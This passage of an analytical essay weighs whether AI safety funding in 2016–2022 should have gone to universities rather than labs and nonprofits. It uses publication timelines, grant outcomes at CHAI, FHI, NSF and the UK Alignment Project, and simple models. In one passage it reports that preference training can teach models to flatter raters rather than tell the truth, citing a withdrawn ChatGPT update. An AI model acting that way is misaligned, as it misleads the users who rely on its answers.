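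| Goal misgeneralization | Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh, DeepMind | May 2021 | ICML 2022 | 14 |
| Locating facts | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | Feb 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 | 10 |
| Latent knowledge | Berkeley, Peking | Dec 2022 | ICLR 2023 | 5 |

These are well-known works, so they can't show how productive a typical researcher was in each setting. They do show that "lab" and "university" are untidy categories. Both OpenAI papers went through the same kind of review that academics face, and three of the papers usually credited to universities had an author at a company. Two InstructGPT authors had left OpenAI by the time the paper came out, one for Anthropic and the other for the Alignment Research Center.

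The delay before publication is a poor measure of speed because it depends mainly on whether a team posts its preprint before or after submitting to a conference. Everyone could read the preprint in the meantime. Anthropic avoided the work of submitting, but its readers didn't get the results any earlier than they would have from a preprint.

A fairer test is how soon each group produced work after it became possible. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. In early September, OpenAI's summarization paper and the academics' MMLU paper appeared within a week of each other. Universities were just as fast when they needed only the interface and an idea. When they needed a model's weights, they could use only what others had released. Meng's team published about eight months after GPT-J came out, though the team also used GPT-2, which had been available for more than two years.

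The labs were clearly faster at preference training. OpenAI went from training models to write summaries to training a general assistant in about 18 months, and Anthropic had its own version weeks later. No university produced anything comparable by the end of 2022, even though Böhm's team had started at about the same time. OpenAI could keep one team working on the same method for years, hire contractors whenever it needed them and reuse its code for each new model. A PhD student whose first paper has already shown that a method works has more reason to move on to something new. So the labs were faster at developing an idea over several large projects, but there's little sign that they came up with new ideas faster.

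### Whether the labs' work was more relevant

Defenders also claim that this work was more relevant. A result counts as relevant here if developers later used it in deployed systems or safety researchers later built on it. This definition excludes research that deserved attention and never got any, but readers can check whether a result meets it.

| Work | Did developers use it? | Does it still matter in 2025–2026? |
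|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's preference training | Yes, in most chatbots | Yes, alongside newer methods |
| Anthropic's assistant | Yes, as a basis for Claude | Yes, developers still balance helpfulness against harm |
| Red-teaming | Yes | Yes, as a routine check before release |
| Transformer circuits | Little | Yes, in interpretability research |
| GPT-2's choice of names | No | Somewhat, as a model for later studies |
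| Adversarial policies | No | Yes, as a warning about highly capable systems |
| ETHICS | Rarely | Hardly |
| MMLU | Yes, to measure ability | Less, because leading models score too well |
| TruthfulQA | Yes, as a test | Less, because better tests exist |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes, as a concept and a standard example |
| Locating facts | Little | Yes for the tracing method, less for the editing |
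| Latent knowledge | No | Partly, in research on detecting lies |

The labs had far more influence on deployed systems than nonprofits or universities did. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with essentially the method Ouyang and colleagues had described, and other companies adopted that method too. Developers have since added methods that need fewer human ratings. Academics at Stanford published one of the most popular, direct preference optimization, in 2023. It doesn't need a separate reward model.

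Universities and labs are much closer in their influence on later safety research. Gleave and others later used the same kind of attack on a Go program, winning more than 97% of games even when the program searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. People still use the CoinRun agent to explain why good behaviour in training may not last. Some results from both universities and labs needed correction. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the place where Meng's method locates a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. The same year, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind showed that many features other than truth could satisfy Burns's formula. The labs' circuits research led to sparse autoencoders, which many people later overrated.

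The access argument therefore explains only part of the record. Researchers needed large models to find out how assistants behave as they grow, but several ideas that safety researchers still use came from work with small models or no models. Defenders might answer that the questions about assistants mattered most, because companies went on to deploy assistants.

Critics can fairly reply that preference training also made products better. In its June 2020 announcement, OpenAI already advertised learning from human feedback as a way for customers to improve the model's performance. In November 2021 it listed its instruction-following models among the improvements to its interface. A model that follows instructions is safer in one sense, but also easier to sell. If ChatGPT's success made companies race harder to build more capable systems, the most relevant safety research of the period may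 have increased the danger it was supposed to reduce.

Paul Christiano, who led the summarization team, defended the research in 2023. He argued that it was a necessary first step towards better methods, and that it had sped up AI development only slightly because others would soon have done something similar. He may be right, but if companies would soon have developed preference training for commercial reasons, safety researchers deserve less credit for its benefits as well as less blame for its harm.

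Commercial use also doesn't show that the method solves the problem that worried its inventors. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned their models with the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. People can reward only what looks good to them, so a model may learn to please them instead of telling them the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had become too flattering, and said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Human ratings will be an even poorer guide when AI systems do work that people can't check.

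The same objection applies to universities. MMLU became one of the most widely quoted tests in the industry, and companies used it mainly to show how capable their models were. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on several supposed safety tests, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA, mostly rose with general ability. A developer could therefore improve its scores by building a more powerful model, which it was going to do anyway. Hendrycks, who had led the work on ETHICS, co-wrote the paper.

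## What universities would have done with the money

Critics and defenders disagree most sharply about what universities would have done with the money that went to labs and nonprofits. Comparing what labs and universities produced can't settle this, because in 2019–2022 the labs could spend far more on the work, and many of the people who most wanted to do it had moved to them. If labs got more done, the reason could be the money, the people or the setting. Separating these explanations would have required giving similar people the same budget at a university, and nobody tried that.

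Researchers inside and outside universities also relied on each other. Jan Leike spent time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he led alignment at OpenAI, and professors studied models that companies had built. Moving the money to universities would have changed the resources available to both groups.

### How much academics contributed without being paid to

In 2020 Leech tried to estimate how much academics were already contributing without EA money. Someone who makes image classifiers harder to fool may help alignment without ever thinking about it, and there are a great many academics. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and estimated the safety-relevant share of their work with a formula:

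SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of academic AI work that is relevant to controlling very advanced AI.
- C is the share of academic AI work on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do.
- S is the share on short-term safety, such as making existing systems more reliable.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

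As an illustration, with numbers that are not Leech's, suppose there are 90,000 academics, and that C is 0.5, S is 0.05, CS is 0.05 and SL is 0.1. The first half of the formula gives 0.0025 and the second gives 0.005, so SR is 0.0075, which is equivalent to 675 people.

These people aren't trying to solve alignment, so Leech assumed their work was 80% less useful for it than work by people who were. That leaves the equivalent of 135 dedicated researchers, which was more than the whole EA-linked field by some of his counts. A 99% discount would leave about 7.

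Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought the discount should be much larger than 80%. He guessed that EA-linked researchers did about 70% of the work, weighted by its value. If there were 100 of them, the academics' 30% would equal the work of about 43 EA-linked researchers. Since 43 is about 6% of 675, his guess implies a discount of about 94%. Counting only the 37 full-time researchers Leech knew of raises the discount to about 98%.

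| Discount on academics' work | Equivalent dedicated researchers | Share of total value from 100 EA-linked researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 338 | 23% |
| 80% | 135 | 43% |
| 94% | 41 | 71% |
| 99% | 7 | 94% |

The answer depends heavily on the discount, which nobody has measured. Shlegeris's 70% was an intuition too, and he gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Another commenter thought not knowing about the risk might make someone's work 10% less useful, or 98% less. The overlap between short-term and long-term safety matters just as much, because SL appears in both halves of the formula. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, every figure for the academics would be a tenth as large. Leech acknowledged that if the two kinds of problem had nothing in common, the academics' contribution would be close to zero.

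Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, and then named two by EA-linked researchers from 2019 alone that seemed more important. Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had come across. But one of Shlegeris's two examples was a report on AI services that Eric Drexler wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Leech had counted as EA.

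Shlegeris objected that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. This is a reason to discount academics who work on other things, but not a professor whom a donor pays to work on alignment full-time. Leech's model is therefore little help in estimating what universities would have achieved with more money, which depends on who would have received it.

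### Endowing a university

A donor could have endowed a chair or an institute and let the university choose the researchers. The commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* who expected universities to relabel their existing work did not worry about this with a project led by a particular professor, such as Stuart Russell or Jacob Steinhardt, because a donor can judge that project on its merits.

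The Future of Humanity Institute began with a broad gift. In 2005 the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Nick Bostrom heard that Martin planned to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's fundraising office. He got enough money to fund a few people for three years. So a broad gift can pay for something new, but the institute received only a small part of this one, and only because Bostrom asked.

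A 2023 programme at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds university research, is a better test of what happens when academics at large compete for safety money. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, and NSF announced $10.9 million for eleven projects. Most were about robots, self-driving cars, power systems or general methods for making learning systems safer. Researchers at Princeton planned a monitor that would step in when a robot was about to do something unsafe, and a Virginia team planned to stress-test driving software with rare but realistic situations. Only the Harvard project's summary mentioned ChatGPT.

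Mallon (2023), *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, a university article about one of the grants, shows why people suspect relabelling. It began with the spread of AI and the release of ChatGPT, but the project was about how learning systems should handle uncertainty in unfamiliar environments, a problem that engineers would have had without ChatGPT. The recipients didn't mislead anyone, though. NSF had asked for research on safe "learning-enabled systems", which include self-driving cars, and Open Philanthropy had also described its aim broadly, as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems. A donor who wanted research on controlling very capable AI would have needed a narrower call for proposals.

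This route is attractive because public budgets are large. NSF spent more than $800 million on AI in the 2023 fiscal year, according to GovCIO Media. One per cent of that would be about $8 million, roughly seven times what Open Philanthropy's first grant paid CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, each year. If early donations had made alignment respectable enough to win even that 1%, they would have brought in many times what they cost. Judging by the eleven projects, though, much of the money would have gone to research on robots.

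### Funding the few professors who cared

A donor could instead have funded professors who already took the problem seriously, but in 2016 there were very few, which limited how much money universities could have used well. Open Philanthropy wrote that Russell seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. At the rate Open Philanthropy paid for Percy Liang's group at Stanford, the $30 million it gave OpenAI would have supported about 54 students through five-year PhDs. At five students per professor, eleven professors would have had to be willing to take them.

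CHAI is the best evidence for this approach. When Open Philanthropy made the first grant, it saw only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one of the funder's technical advisers. The centre lasted, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021. According to CHAI's *Progress Report*, its students published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023. Four finished PhDs and went to DeepMind, Berkeley's AI lab, Carnegie Mellon and FAR.AI. CHAI (2021) had announced that two of its researchers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Karthika Mohan, were becoming assistant professors at MIT and Oregon State respectively, where they could train their own students.

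Thirty-two papers show that the centre was productive, but not how many were good or would have appeared without the grants. Russell already had money from DARPA (the US defence research agency) and other funders, and had applied to NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. But the centre itself depended on new funding, so at least some of the work probably did too.

Even CHAI worked with machine learning researchers employed by an outside nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy later gave the nonprofit $705,000, partly to pay for them. Money could also narrow the computing gap. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley about $2.6 million over three years so that Steinhardt's lab could buy computing power.

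### What went wrong at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, shows how this approach could fail. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) announced up to £13.4 million over three years, some of it conditional on hiring. The institute called it the largest donation in the faculty's history. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds, and much of the money remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

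Staff had complained about administration for years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024) extracts a final report by Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers. One small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account, even after the funder and the university had approved it. Ough describes a donor who offered money to expand a Covid forecasting project. Accepting the money proved too difficult, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

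The institute was also partly to blame. Sandberg conceded that it hadn't put enough effort into its relationship with the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, thought Bostrom's poor management of that relationship was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy had asked the university's head to give it more autonomy, which staff said was badly received. A racist email Bostrom had written in 1996 also caused a scandal. Oxford investigated him in 2023 and accepted that his apology was sincere, and Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. He was told the institute was closing because Oxford lacked the capacity to manage it.

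Much of this came from a disagreement about standards. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Critics of bypassing academia want the faculty's standard to count for more. Ough noted in November 2024 that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre with similar interests, had survived in the same faculty. The Future of Humanity Institute might have lasted longer if it had behaved more like that centre, but doing so would have made it a different institute.

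Defenders can reasonably argue from this case that a donor's money can't produce research if the university won't allow hiring. But it is a single case, from a philosophy faculty smaller than the institute it was supposed to manage. CHAI, in a large computer science department, had no comparable crisis. Some of the work continued elsewhere. An account in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* credits the researchers who left with helping to build a network of new nonprofits. So the field outside universities included people a university had failed to keep.

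### Nonprofits that had to publish

Donors could also have kept funding nonprofits but required them to submit their main results for outside review. David Krueger proposed something similar, making grants conditional on legible results. This arrangement would have avoided Oxford's hiring rules and let researchers work on alignment full time.

Preparing and revising papers for review takes time. If it took a fifth of a nonprofit's working hours, ten researchers would do the research of eight. That would be worthwhile if outsiders found a broken proof or a missing comparison before others had spent a year building on the work, but not if researchers started choosing easy problems to please referees. A funder could limit that danger by paying for reviews directly and publishing them, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's work in 2016, instead of judging researchers by how many papers they publish.

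Such a rule would have answered much of the criticism about rigor without anyone needing to know whether universities would have done better. It would have done less for training, because referees don't provide the years of supervision that a PhD student gets. It's also the least tested of these options. Redwood's paper on its injury classifier went through review at NeurIPS, but Redwood chose to submit it, and we can't tell from one careful paper how a whole field would respond to a rule.

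### What newer grants can show

The UK AI Security Institute has since combined several of these approaches. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) offered more than £15 million for alignment research. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* reported that universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams could all apply. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

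The AI Security Institute reduced the risk of relabelling by asking specifically for alignment research and having its own scientists support the grant recipients. Five of the seven advisory board members named by the government work at universities, and the other two are Shlegeris and a researcher at Google DeepMind. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute also offered computing power, which many academics lack.

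| Programme | Money | Recipients | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, 2016 and 2021 | $17.5 million over ten years | UC Berkeley | 32 student papers in one year, and new professors at MIT and Oregon State |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2018 | Up to £13.4 million over three years | Oxford | Much of it unspent, and the institute closed in 2024 |
| NSF's safety programme, 2023 | $10.9 million | 11 projects at US universities | Mostly projects on robots, vehicles and control |
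| Alignment Project, 2025–2026 | More than £27 million | 60 projects in eight countries | Too early to judge |

The strongest evidence from the Alignment Project so far is about demand for funding. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. A smaller British programme, on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI risks, drew over 300 applications for 20 grants of up to £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. Many researchers will now propose safety projects if funding is available. However, applying for a grant takes much less commitment than building a career in the field, and these researchers applied after AI had become famous.

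### Why universities became interested

By late 2025, academics were calling AI safety a "super hot topic", according to Transformer. If they became interested anyway, bypassing them may have set the field back only a few years. Critics would say that they would have become interested sooner with earlier funding.

The timing suggests that the main cause was the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. CHAI called it a turning point that took the promise and dangers of AI out of hypothetical debate. In 2023 a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam predicted in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that public interest would bring many more academics into AI safety. One faculty member there was already planning a course that would cover how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and four others had begun reading about existential risk from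 AI.

But some of the change had begun earlier. Leech wrote in 2020 that junior academics were much more favourable to alignment than their seniors. Planning for the NSF programme probably also began before ChatGPT's release. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) appeared on 27 February, only three months after the release, and a government agency would normally need longer to agree a joint programme with private donors.

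Earlier grants, such as the Future of Life Institute's, had also attracted some academics, but most of their colleagues stayed away for years afterwards. It seems likely that most would have stayed away until AI systems were good enough to make the danger believable, which no grant to a university in 2017 could have achieved. It is possible, but seems less likely, that the earlier grants were too small.

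Work outside universities may also have helped by giving academics specific problems to study. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* thought the alignment community should produce its own equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that a university team's neural network won in 2012, and leave academics to solve it. Experiments on language models and published methods for training them gave professors problems they could turn into papers. If academics needed such problems first, some work outside universities had to come before the growth inside them. Others doubted that anyone could usefully simplify alignment before understanding it much better.

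The new academic work may also differ from what the early donors wanted. Commenters on the Amsterdam student's post expected this work to focus on near-term problems, because PhD students must publish and conferences tend to accept methods that demonstrably work. One predicted that most of it would do nothing to prevent extinction, but that 0.05% might be critical because academia is so large. The same commenter thought EA donors should usually avoid projects that ordinary academic funders were likely to support. On that view, the early donors were right to fund work outside universities, provided the academic money would eventually come.

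Earlier funding would probably have helped most by producing more supervisors. A student who started a PhD in 2017 could have finished in 2022 and become a professor soon after, just as large numbers of beginners began looking for someone to teach them. Hadfield-Menell joined MIT in time to do this. A few dozen more professors like him would have been ready to teach when alignment became fashionable, though they wouldn't have made it fashionable in 2019.

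### How the time available changes the answer

A lost year of research matters much more if there are five years left than if there are fifty. Leech called his argument extremely sensitive to forecasts of when AI will match people at most tasks. He thought that someone who expects this very soon shouldn't spend years building an academic career, while someone who expects it in a century can think universities hopelessly inefficient and still expect them to contribute a lot.

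To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a donor can fund ten nonprofit researchers, who each do one unit of useful work a year, or, for the same money, ten PhD students, who together do four. After five years the students graduate, and from then on other employers pay them and each does one unit a year. The donor then funds ten new students.

| Years since the first grant | Total from the nonprofit | Total from PhDs, if every graduate stays in the field | Total from PhDs, if half stay |
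|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 65 |
| 15 | 150 | 210 | 135 |
| 20 | 200 | 380 | 230 |

The PhDs overtake the nonprofit after about 11 years if every graduate stays, and after about 17 if half leave. For a donor starting in 2017, that is roughly 2028 or 2034. Two donors who agree about how good universities are could therefore still make opposite choices if one expects transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) in ten years and the other in twenty.

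The calculation favours universities by assuming that someone else will hire the graduates to work on safety, which was doubtful in 2017. It also counts research from 2018 as equal in value to research from 2028, although later researchers can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. The greater value of later research is a reason to train people early, so that they are experienced when those systems arrive. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everything the nonprofit's staff teach newcomers, and some nonprofits now mainly train people.

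Whether the harm was permanent depends on when transformative AI arrives. Professors have taken up the subject and governments now fund it, so the damage to the field's standing among academics looks largely repairable. But a student who starts a PhD in 2026 won't finish until about 2031. If transformative AI arrives before then, it will be too late to make up for the supervisors universities could have trained from 2017 onwards.
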